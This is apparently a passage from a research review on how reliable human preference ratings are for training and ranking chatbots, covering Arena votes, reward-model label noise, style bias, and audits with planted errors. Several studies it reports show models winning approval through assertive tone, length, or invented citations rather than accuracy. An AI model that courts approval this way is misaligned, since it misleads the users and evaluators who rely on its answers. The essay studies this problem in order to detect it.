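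If the two reactor prompts are equivalent, at least one of those averages must be wrong. A researcher can know this without any ground truth, but she can't tell which average is wrong, and she would miss any error that affected both equally. Also, only one researcher judged the prompts equivalent. Someone could object that the higher-scoring prompt, which mentions "ignoring alarms", is more blatant.

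Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if developers used only scores from consistent raters. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among a few of the same rater's scores picked at random. A low ratio means that the rater scores prompts within a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference. When the researchers split the raters at the median ratio, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average.

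To see whether this would change the labels, they repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. They report in the abstract that filtering flips 18.6% of prompts, but the counts are easier to interpret because each comes from a specific comparison.

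The choice of raters therefore affects the labels, but this does not show that the consistent half is right. The ratio can also mislead when a theme contains both mild and severe prompts, because a rater who correctly tells them apart will look less consistent than one who does not. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, and they describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating. For example, a rater who always favours confident citations is perfectly consistent but biased.

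Still, the basic check costs little. They recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items and estimate that a 5% repeat would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

A rater's fluent explanation is poor evidence of why they voted as they did. Wu's participants each judged 20 pairs and had to justify some of their choices on a separate page. For four of the pairs, that page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. In 91% of these trials they did not object. Many praised the answer they had rejected, and their explanations were about as long as those for real choices. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing, but their explanations would still be poor evidence of their reasons. The results do not show that the original votes were mistaken.

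### Rankings that two votes can change

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how much Arena's ranking depends on individual votes. Trying every small set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that contributed most, refitted the Bradley-Terry model and checked whether the order had changed. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but refitting confirms any change it finds. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first.

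Two votes can do this only if the leading models are almost tied. The result is a good reason not to put much weight on a narrow lead, particularly in a small sample. (By June 2026, Arena (2026) claimed more than 82 million votes, though it spreads them over many models.) The result doesn't show whether the votes are biased. Huang and colleagues found rankings from MT-bench, a smaller benchmark, noticeably more robust, which they thought was likely due to its expert raters and carefully written prompts.

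A ranking can also be wrong even if it would survive the removal of many votes. Suppose A is the better model, but B wins 6,200 of 10,000 votes between them because raters overrate B. Someone would have to delete more than 2,400 of B's wins to put A ahead, so the incorrect ranking would do very well on this test.

Another internal check is whether a single score per model can explain the votes. If it can, two models' records against shared opponents should predict how they fare against each other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that this prediction fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of the votes that had a winner, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Accounting for this effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

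A misfit like this shows that the Bradley-Terry formula is too simple. Voters can still be wrong when the formula fits perfectly, because it can exactly fit an error that adds a fixed amount to a model's appeal.

### A fixed object and a moving standard

When approval of chatbots changes over time, either the chatbots or their judges may have changed. To tell which, researchers can have people rate the same item repeatedly. If the ratings shift, the item can't be the cause.

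In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied this idea to Arena's public log. They kept only the votes in which each model was either a dated version that its maker had promised not to alter or a model whose weights anyone could download. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or declare both answers bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

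Most of the evidence suggests that the voters changed, rather than the prompts or the website. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. It was 1.03 when they compared votes only within periods between changes to the site's voting page. Individual voters, whom the log identifies by network address, became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The log doesn't contain the text of prompts or answers, so an unmeasured change in what people asked remains possible.

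Voters' choices between two answers did not drift in the same way. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner stayed flat. "Stronger" means only that the model won more votes overall, so the flat share shows that voters' relative preferences were steady. It does not rule out a steady error in those preferences.

The data cannot identify the better standard, as two answers from the earlier table show. Answer A has an apparent quality of 2 and answer B has 2.5. A voter who accepts anything above 2.2 picks B. Her vote changes to "both are bad" whether she raises her threshold to 2.7 or keeps it at 2.2 but reads more closely and notices flaws that take half a point off each answer.

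If people learned to spot real flaws, the 2023 votes were too generous and the 2024 votes are more accurate. If people only came to expect more, the old answers are as useful as before, and neither year's standard is necessarily wrong. To tell which happened, Chen and colleagues suggest giving voters answers with known flaws, which provides a standard independent of the votes. They also argue against removing all drift, because a measure of users' current satisfaction should reflect any real growth in their needs.

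Unchanged models also provide a reference for measuring drift in the ratings. Of 18 models with enough votes, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. When the researchers measured each month's shift on other pairs and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This correction makes verdicts from different months comparable, but it does not make them correct. If voters overlooked invented citations throughout, the trend would not show it.

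### Predicting the next vote

Developers commonly test a reward model by holding back some of the ratings and counting how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Wu's experiment shows that this measure, called pairwise accuracy, can miss much of the damage done by wrong labels. He trained reward models on 160,800 rated pairs after swapping the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he left unchanged. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two types of model by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, its accuracy was still above 61%. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, and halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For the larger type, the gap halved at about 33%.

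Random label errors can shrink an answer's lead without changing which answer is ahead. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer X, and that 30% of all labels then flip at random. X now wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the labels. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which answer is ahead, but X's lead on the Bradley-Terry scale falls from 0.85 to 0.32.

The harm also depends on which pairs contain the errors. When Wu swapped the preferences in the closest 30% of pairs, the reward model learned almost nothing useful, whereas swapping the 30% with the clearest winners did much less harm. Real raters are plausibly easiest to sway on close pairs.

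Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A model trained with half its labels swapped picked answers no better than random ones, but its scores for them kept rising as the number of answers grew. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the unswapped ratings, so the final standard was again human votes.

Wu swapped labels only in the training data and left the test labels clean. A shared error would affect both, because the same kind of rater labels the training and test pairs. Fresh raters of the standing-desk answers would still split 70 to 30 in favour of the invented studies, so a reward model that correctly scored the invented studies lower would match only 30% of their votes, while one that scored them higher would match 70%.

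Arena now uses this kind of prediction to rank models. AutoEval, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates to 30 July 2026, scores a new model before many people have voted on it. According to Arena, the new model answers real prompts that another model has already answered. A reward model trained on millions of past votes scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference into an estimated chance that the new model would win. Arena then combines these estimates, as artificial votes, with the human votes on other models and computes the ranking in the usual way.

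To validate the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score the models released after that. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. Arena also reports that when two models' live-vote scores differ by more than 15 points, AutoEval always picks the one with the higher score.

This is strong evidence that AutoEval can predict what Arena's visitors will prefer, as Arena intended, but not that they prefer the right answers. If AutoEval marked down invented citations that voters overlook, its correlation with their votes would fall and it would look worse. Testing on later votes does show whether the reward model has kept up with changes in taste, and Arena calls human preferences "a moving target". Two weeks before AutoEval appeared, Arena launched a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into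 account, which suggests it recognises that votes leave something out.

### What raters reward

Researchers can also look for the features of an answer that go with winning. Arena's style control does this for appearance. As Bakshi and colleagues describe it, it adds the length and formatting of the two answers to the model of each vote. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting)

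The same two models are compared many times, and each sometimes writes the longer answer. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the fitted β₁ is positive. The strengths a and b then estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long and formatted alike. Suppose A wins 60% of votes, a lead of about 0.4 in log-odds, and usually writes the longer answer. If length accounts for 0.3 of that lead, the remaining 0.1 corresponds to winning between 52% and 53% of votes.

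β₁ may reflect real quality as well as bias, since long answers may win because they are thorough or only because they look it. If a model's longer answers contain more of what people need, subtracting the effect of length removes real quality. In the notation used earlier, the regression divides apparent quality s into a part that varies with length and a part that does not, and either part can contain both true quality u and shared error b.

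A preference for headings and bullet points may also be sound, since a reader may want an answer that is easier to follow. It leads to error when she chooses an answer she would reject by her own standard, for instance because neat formatting kept her from noticing a wrong dose. Votes on ordinary answers can't show how often that happens, but an experiment that changes only the formatting can come closer.

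Style control also covers only the features that somebody thought to include. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find features without naming them in advance. The method converts each answer's text into a long list of numbers, then subtracts one list from the other for each pair of answers. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features, breaks these differences into features that people can often describe. As in style control, a logistic regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning. Across seven datasets, a few describable features accounted for most of what was predictable in raters' choices.

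Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences that a dataset could reveal and those that its raters express. If the two answers in every pair are the same length, no analysis of the votes can detect a preference for longer answers, however strong. A developer who finds no sign of a bias therefore needs to check whether the paired answers differed in ways that could have revealed it.

The method can find a suspicious preference that nobody had thought of, but someone still has to judge whether it is a mistake. For answers like the two about standing desks, the method might well report that raters favour detailed references, but it would be much less likely to report that they favour invented ones, because invented and real references look almost the same.

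## Audits against known answers

An audit is a systematic version of checks such as looking up a reference to see whether it exists. A researcher chooses questions whose answers she can verify, collects ratings in the usual way, and compares a sample of the ratings with ground truth, a standard of correctness independent of the raters.

### Running an audit

The researcher draws a random sample of questions that people really ask, keeps those with a checkable answer, and records how many she drops. Searching for striking mistakes instead would show that raters sometimes err, but not how often. She then collects two answers to each question. Pairs with exactly one correct answer are the most informative, because a rater who prefers the incorrect answer has made an error.

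Next the auditor writes the answer key by checking the answers directly, such as by running the program, finding the cited paper or working out the sum. Where no such check exists, she can use an expert's judgement, but then the key is itself a rating. Whoever writes the key should not know which model wrote each answer or which answer the raters chose, since either could sway a borderline decision. The raters see the answers in random order with the models' names hidden. They should have their ordinary instructions, pay and time, because unusually careful raters would not show how ordinary ratings go wrong.

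Suppose, as an invented example, that the researcher has 400 pairs with exactly one correct answer, and that one rater judges each pair. The raters prefer the wrong answer in 88 pairs, or 22%. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 26%. The raters also say of each answer separately whether they accept it as right:

| | Rater accepts it | Rater rejects it | Total |
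|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Wrong answer | 140 | 260 | 400 |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right, here 140 of 400, or 35%. It is higher than 22% because a rater can accept both answers in a pair and still prefer the correct one.

The false approval rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 140 of 480, or 29%. That share depends on the proportion of wrong answers in the audit, which here is half. If only 10% were wrong, raters who accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before would accept 765 correct answers and 35 wrong ones out of every 1,000. About 4% of the accepted answers would then be wrong, but the false approval rate would still be 35%. The false approval rate could rise if training on ratings made a model's mistakes harder to spot, which a researcher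 can test by running the same audit before and after RLHF.

### Telling shared error from random error

The figure of 22% does not show whether the raters err separately or together. To find out, the researcher has five people judge each pair and takes the majority verdict. If every rater has a 22% chance of error on every pair, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five slip at once. This happens in about 7% of pairs:

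10 × 0.22³ × 0.78² + 5 × 0.22⁴ × 0.78 + 0.22⁵ ≈ 0.074

Suppose instead that a fifth of the pairs contain a trap, such as an invented citation. Raters choose the wrong answer 90% of the time in those pairs and 5% of the time in the others. A single rater is again wrong in 22% of pairs, but a majority of five is wrong in 20%.

A majority error near 20% therefore shows that the errors have a common source in the pairs themselves. The obvious source is a shared error like the trap, though there is another possibility. Raters might judge 56% of the pairs perfectly and guess on the other 44% because those are too hard for them. A majority of guesses is wrong half the time, so the majority error would be 22%. The individual votes help to tell these cases apart, because guesses are usually divided and traps produce near-unanimous mistakes:

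| Source of error | One rater wrong | Majority of five wrong | At least four of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, equally likely on every pair | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Traps in a fifth of the pairs | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Guessing on 44% of the pairs | 22% | 22% | 8% |

In 400 pairs, at least four raters would choose the wrong answer in about 73 pairs if traps caused the errors, and in about 33 if guessing did. The difference matters to a developer because traps favour whichever model produces more of them, whereas guessing wastes votes without favouring either model.

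### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys contain mistakes too, and a simple correction allows for them. Let k be the share of pairs in which the key marks the wrong answer as correct, e the raters' true error rate, and d the share of pairs in which the rater and the key disagree. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated,

d = e(1 − k) + (1 − e)k, so e = (d − k) / (1 − 2k)

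If raters disagree with the answer key on 22% of items and the key is wrong on 5%, the raters' true error rate is about 19%, so ignoring the key's mistakes would overstate it.

The correction fails if the raters make the same mistakes that are in the key. If they choose the wrong answer in every pair where the key is wrong, those pairs count as agreement, and the true error rate is 27%. If they choose the right answer in all of those pairs, the true rate is 17%. A researcher who knows only that 5% of the key is wrong therefore can't narrow the raters' error rate in this sample further than 17% to 27%.

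When someone checks single items rather than pairs, she may miss faults more often than she invents them, so the correction needs two error rates. If she finds fault with a share q of the items, wrongly faults a share f of the good ones and misses a share m of the bad ones, the true share of bad items is

(q − f) / (1 − f − m)

The adjustment for errors that an annotator misses can be large. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied photo collections used to test image-recognition systems. In part of one collection, an annotator judged 41% of the labels wrong, and the adjustment raised the estimate to 57%.

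Guo's main finding is that when many image-recognition systems all disagree with a label, the label itself is often wrong. In ImageNet, 11.1% of 50,000 labels were wrong according to a later relabelling by people. Among the images that all 66 of a group of systems got "wrong", the figure was 61%, so these shared failures were mostly due to errors in the key. The same thing can happen in an audit of human raters. If 20 of the 400 invented pairs have a faulty key and the raters judge those pairs well, nearly all 20 will be among the pairs in which the majority seems to be wrong. The pairs that seem to show shared error most clearly are therefore also the most likely to have a faulty key. Chew and colleagues warn that annotators may also agree on a label that differs from the key because the item has more than one defensible reading.

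To correct for errors in the answer key, auditors can recheck the pairs where the raters and the key disagree, along with a random sample of the pairs where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements can lower the measured error rate but never raise it, because it misses every mistake that the raters and the key share.

Tests of reward models have the same weakness. In the factuality section of RewardBench 2, the "correct" answer is an ordinary reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the "wrong" one comes from the same model when instructed to include subtle errors. The section includes only pairs on which two AI judges agreed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of models' successes and failures to pick out 20 suspicious items from that section. About half had the wrong label. Some of the supposedly correct answers contained made-up claims, and others were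 vague refusals. Because the method selected suspicious items, the error rate across the whole section may be much lower.

### Two audits from 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed early on that a model can please raters without gaining knowledge. They trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT on its published conversations. They then had 71 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without telling them which was which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. About 70% of the imitation models' answers were rated equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

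The training brought no improvement on tests with known answers. The larger model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style instead. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitation model produced a neat list in ChatGPT's style that was completely inaccurate.

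The crowd workers were partly right. The imitation models followed instructions much better than the models they started from, and raters gave higher marks to larger models, which also did better on the tests. The study shows that a model's ratings and its factual accuracy can move in opposite directions, but it cannot show how many of the 255 verdicts were mistaken, because the test questions were different from the prompts that people rated.

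Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, came closer to the audit described above, because their raters judged answers that the researchers had also checked. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared its answers sentence by sentence with the human answers that the questioners had accepted, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

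Twelve programmers then compared a human answer and a ChatGPT answer to the same question, giving 56 pairs of ratings. They failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers as wrong, which is their false approval rate. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

The 77% covers only the comparisons in which programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer. Multiplying the two percentages shows that they chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons. On average, they rated the human answers as more correct (4.41 versus 3.21 out of 5), so they ranked the two sources correctly.

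The mistakes are still informative because these raters were trying to choose correct answers. Ten of the 12 named correctness as the main influence on their preference. All of them tested at least one answer by running code, and many searched for documentation. When they missed an error, they commonly blamed the answer's thorough and readable explanation. Their choices were therefore mistakes by their own standard rather than a preference for politeness over correctness. However, the sample is small, and participants could tell which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so some may have chosen based on the source.

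### Citations that do not support the claim

The best evidence on citations comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used a version of Arena for chatbots that search the web. The researchers collected over 12,000 votes in seven weeks and added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, as style control does. Answers with more citations tended to win.

Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the cited web pages supported the answers' claims in about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims, read the page cited for each one, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. In the fitted model, the coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit lead in either would raise an answer's chance of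 winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

On this evidence, voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as relevant ones, as the raters of the standing-desk answers did. But Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, so it cannot show that the citations caused the votes. Answers with many citations may also cover more ground. The "irrelevant" category is also broad, and includes pages on a related subject and claims that go slightly beyond their source, which are less serious faults than citing an invented study. A language model assigned the labels used as the answer key, and some of them are wrong.

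Some raters do not favour citations in this way. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had chosen between two AI answers to a scientific question. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win when its lead in citations was one standard deviation larger. Answers that drew on a wider variety of sources were slightly more likely to win. The estimates controlled for answer length and for differences in what the answers covered.

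In another 169 comparisons, raters with doctoral-level training marked down answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list. These raters paid attention to citations, but a reader can notice such a mismatch without opening the sources, so the result does not show that they would have caught a real paper cited for a claim it never made.

The two groups differ in expertise and in what they asked, and Hou and colleagues used a different statistical model from Miroyan and colleagues. Any of these differences might explain the opposite results. Human raters do not seem to have a fixed preference for more citations, so changing who gives the ratings or how they give them could improve the ratings.

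### Inaccurate medical answers

Readers often cannot check the answers to important medical questions. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

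Ninety-six members of the public read a selection of these answers, mixed with the doctors' own, without being told the source. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the advice in the low-accuracy answers as in the others.

If every low-accuracy answer were wrong, the false approval rate would be 87%. Approval would then be almost no evidence of accuracy. If half of a chatbot's answers were accurate, only 52% of the answers that participants approved of would be accurate.

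The answer key is too uncertain to support such a stark conclusion. An answer that received three maybes and a yes counted as low-accuracy, though no physician had called it wrong. The physicians also knew that the answers came from an AI. Three of them later rated doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and scored the AI's answers as significantly less accurate than the doctors'. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. If knowing the source made the first group too strict, some of the answers that the public accepted were more accurate than their labels indicated.

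The participants judged answers one at a time, so the study measures what people accept, not which of two answers they would choose. They were also imagining themselves as the patient. Someone who has the illness might read more carefully or be more eager to believe the answer.

### Votes on Arena and on code

Surge AI reports in an undated post that it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells ratings and other data from human workers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In one of the post's two examples, a voter chose an answer that wrongly treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one covers 117.

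Surge AI's 52% figure is much weaker evidence than the cake pan example. Surge AI does not say how it chose the votes, whether its reviewers knew the results, or what standard they used for questions with no right answer. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random voting would produce about as much disagreement, so the figure would imply that the votes are no better than noise. Miroyan and colleagues found much higher agreement when three expert annotators judged 100 examples from Search Arena. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time. Both exercises compare one opinion with another, so neither measures the share of votes that went to a wrong answer.

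Code should be easier to check, since a researcher can run it. Copilot Arena asks programmers to choose between suggested pieces of code. Its rankings correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular tests of whether code works, as Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-IF*. This could mean that programmers often choose broken code, but Zhong and colleagues suggest instead that people also care whether the code does what they asked in the way they asked.

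In their example, a user asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop. A program that calls itself instead of looping passes every test but isn't what the user asked for. The researchers wrote automatic checks for 30 instructions of this kind, on matters such as style, documentation and error handling. They then tested whether code from 31 models worked and whether it followed the instructions. The two scores combined matched the models' ratings on Arena's coding prompts better than either score alone.

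An auditor who used only the tests as the answer key would therefore have counted some sound preferences as errors. The key has to cover what the user wanted, including the parts that are tedious to check. However, Zhong and colleagues compared whole models, and averages can match well even when many individual votes favor code that fails.

### From an error rate to a ranking

Raters can make many mistakes and still rank two models correctly. In another invented case, model A answers 80% of questions correctly, model B answers 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only A is right in 24% of pairs, and only B is right in 14%. If raters choose the wrong answer in 22% of those pairs, whichever model wrote it, A still wins more of them than B (21.8% of all pairs against 16.2%).

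In the other 62% of pairs, both models are right or both are wrong, so something other than correctness decides the vote. If B has a more pleasing style and wins 55% of these pairs, it finishes just ahead overall, with 50.3% of the votes. An audit restricted to pairs with exactly one correct answer would have measured the raters' error accurately but missed most of the reason for the wrong ranking. To find that reason, the researcher also needs to include pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, and count how often each model wins them.

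As models improve, pairs with exactly one correct answer become rarer. Two models that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, produce such a pair in fewer than one comparison in ten. Raters then base even more of their votes on style, unless the researcher chooses harder questions.

### Questions with no simple key

Even on Search Arena, where visitors came to use a search tool, only 19.3% of prompts were simple factual questions. An error rate from an audit of factual questions may not apply to the rest. Raters could be more accurate on recipes, because they know what they like to eat, and less accurate on career advice, because nothing in the answer shows whether it will work.

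Audits can cover more responses by checking the facts in open-ended answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) tried this on a small scale with conversations that people had rated. In a sample of 50, only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly inexact number or a made-up book title credited to a real author. In two cases, the user had picked the response with the most errors.

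The answer key in this kind of audit can be wrong, and raters may reject accurate answers. Some of the false statistics also appeared in reputable sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, so an auditor who relied on a good reference work could have marked them as correct. One user who asked whether COVID vaccines were safe dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda, and more time to check would probably not have changed that vote. Error counts also don't determine which answer is better. A traveler may reasonably prefer an itinerary with a wrong date for a cathedral to an accurate one that leaves no time for lunch.

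## Experiments with planted errors and controlled changes

An audit needs an answer key, and nobody can write one for a travel plan or a letter to a landlord. A researcher can still test the raters, because she can make an answer worse without knowing how good it is. A diagnostic probe is a test in which raters judge material whose flaws or single altered feature the experimenter knows in advance.

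In some experiments, researchers plant an error in an answer, such as replacing a real study with an invented one, and check whether the ratings fall. In others, they keep the content the same and change something that should not affect the ratings, such as adding an opening compliment or making the tone more confident. If the ratings change, that irrelevant feature is influencing the raters.

In the earlier notation, votes reveal differences in apparent quality s but cannot separate true quality u from shared error b. When an experimenter edits an answer, apparent quality changes by

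Δs = Δu + Δb

She made the edit, so she knows something about Δu. A planted flaw makes Δu negative, so if s stays the same, b must have risen by as much as u fell. If an edit doesn't change the content, Δu is zero, and any change in s is a change in error. The original answer's u and b remain unknown, but they cancel out.

### Why an edit can show cause

Ordinary votes show which features are correlated with winning, and style control adjusts for some of them, but neither shows the effect of a feature by itself. Suppose 80% of the confident answers on a website are correct, but only 50% of the hesitant ones are. Raters who check every answer and accept only correct ones will accept the two groups at those same rates. An analyst who saw only the votes and the tone would conclude that raters prefer confidence, even though tone didn't affect any of their decisions.

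An experimenter can write each answer in both a confident and a hesitant tone, then toss a coin to decide which version a rater sees. Both versions make the same claims, so they are correct equally often. If the confident versions get higher ratings, their tone is the cause. The coin toss also prevents one version from going mostly to generous raters.

The same method could test whether voters on Search Arena really reward irrelevant citations. An experimenter would show all voters the same answer text, but some would see it with links that support it, some with links to irrelevant pages, and some with no links.

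Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. "Standing desks reduce back pain" sounds more confident than "standing desks may reduce back pain", but it also makes a stronger claim, so a rater is right to mark it down when the evidence is thin. The experimenter therefore has to check the facts in the edited answers as well as collect ratings.

### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, used both planted errors and controlled changes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others an instruction to be cautious and uncertain, to use technical language, or to use words suited to a child. The baseline prompts had no added instruction.

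The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of paid raters scored the answers for overall quality, and a second group marked their errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, and these ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error. It excludes refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers.

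| Hidden instruction | Paid raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The paid raters reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, but the researchers found the opposite. A developer who used the raters' reports to choose between these tones would have picked the one with the most errors. The same reversal appeared when raters and researchers checked whether answers misrepresented information in the request. Complex language caused no such reversal. The raters reported about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex answers.

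If the researchers' 300 checks were spread evenly over the five instructions, each of their percentages rests on about 60 answers and could be off by around 10 percentage points. Raters failed to report most of the errors, and this shortfall is much too large to be chance. The error rate was 12 points higher for assertive answers than for cautious ones, but a gap that size could be chance in samples this small. The raters' shortfall grew from about 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones, an increase of a little over two standard errors by a rough calculation. That is reasonable evidence that raters miss more errors when answers are assertive, though a larger repeat would help. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledged that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

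Another problem is that the hidden instructions produced new answers instead of rewording existing ones. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Their checks account for differences in the number of errors, but not for the possibility that errors in the assertive answers were harder to spot for some reason other than tone.

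The raters who marked errors were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, a median of over £13 an hour. A typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look anything up.

Raters in the same study did much better at catching a different planted flaw. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for another prompt. Raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge factuality regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the details. Raters who catch one kind of flaw may still miss another, so passing an attention check is weak evidence that they notice false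 statements.

### False answers and short answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some versions were correct, and others contained planted factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The researchers reviewed all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

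They then compared every version with every other, in both orders, which makes 5,280 comparisons. The crowd consisted of 377 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country also judged 200 of the comparisons. Wu and Aji called them experts, though they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The scores use a chess-style scale on which every version starts at 1,000:

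| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

Three major errors lowered an answer's score with the crowd by 66 points, while halving its length lowered it by 121. With the experts, the major errors lowered the score by 270 points and the shortening by 133. These scores imply that a long answer with major errors would get about 58% of the crowd's votes against a short correct one, and about 31% of the experts' votes, counting ties as half.

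Some preference for the longer answers is reasonable because they contain more information, but these errors were obvious. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Carelessness explains part of the result. The crowd's scores stay close to 1,000, as happens when many votes are nearly random, and agreement between the crowd and the experts was very low (kappa = 0.08). But random votes would not put long false answers ahead of short correct ones, so many raters must also have favoured longer answers.

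Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, to test whether the crowd had noticed the errors but cared more about detail. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave the short correct answers 963 points and the short answers with major errors 955. A gap of 8 points predicts a split of about 51 to 49, so most of these raters either did not recognise the errors or did not look for them. The experts did better but still missed some errors. Their scores are less certain, because some versions appeared in only 28 of their comparisons.

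In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues measured how confident people were in an AI's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People tended to overestimate how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The study did not measure preferences, but raters will presumably tend to favour answers they believe.

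Steyvers and colleagues then adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. People became better at estimating the AI's accuracy and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Tone can therefore carry useful information, and it would not be a mistake for raters to reward confidence if models sounded confident only when they were right.

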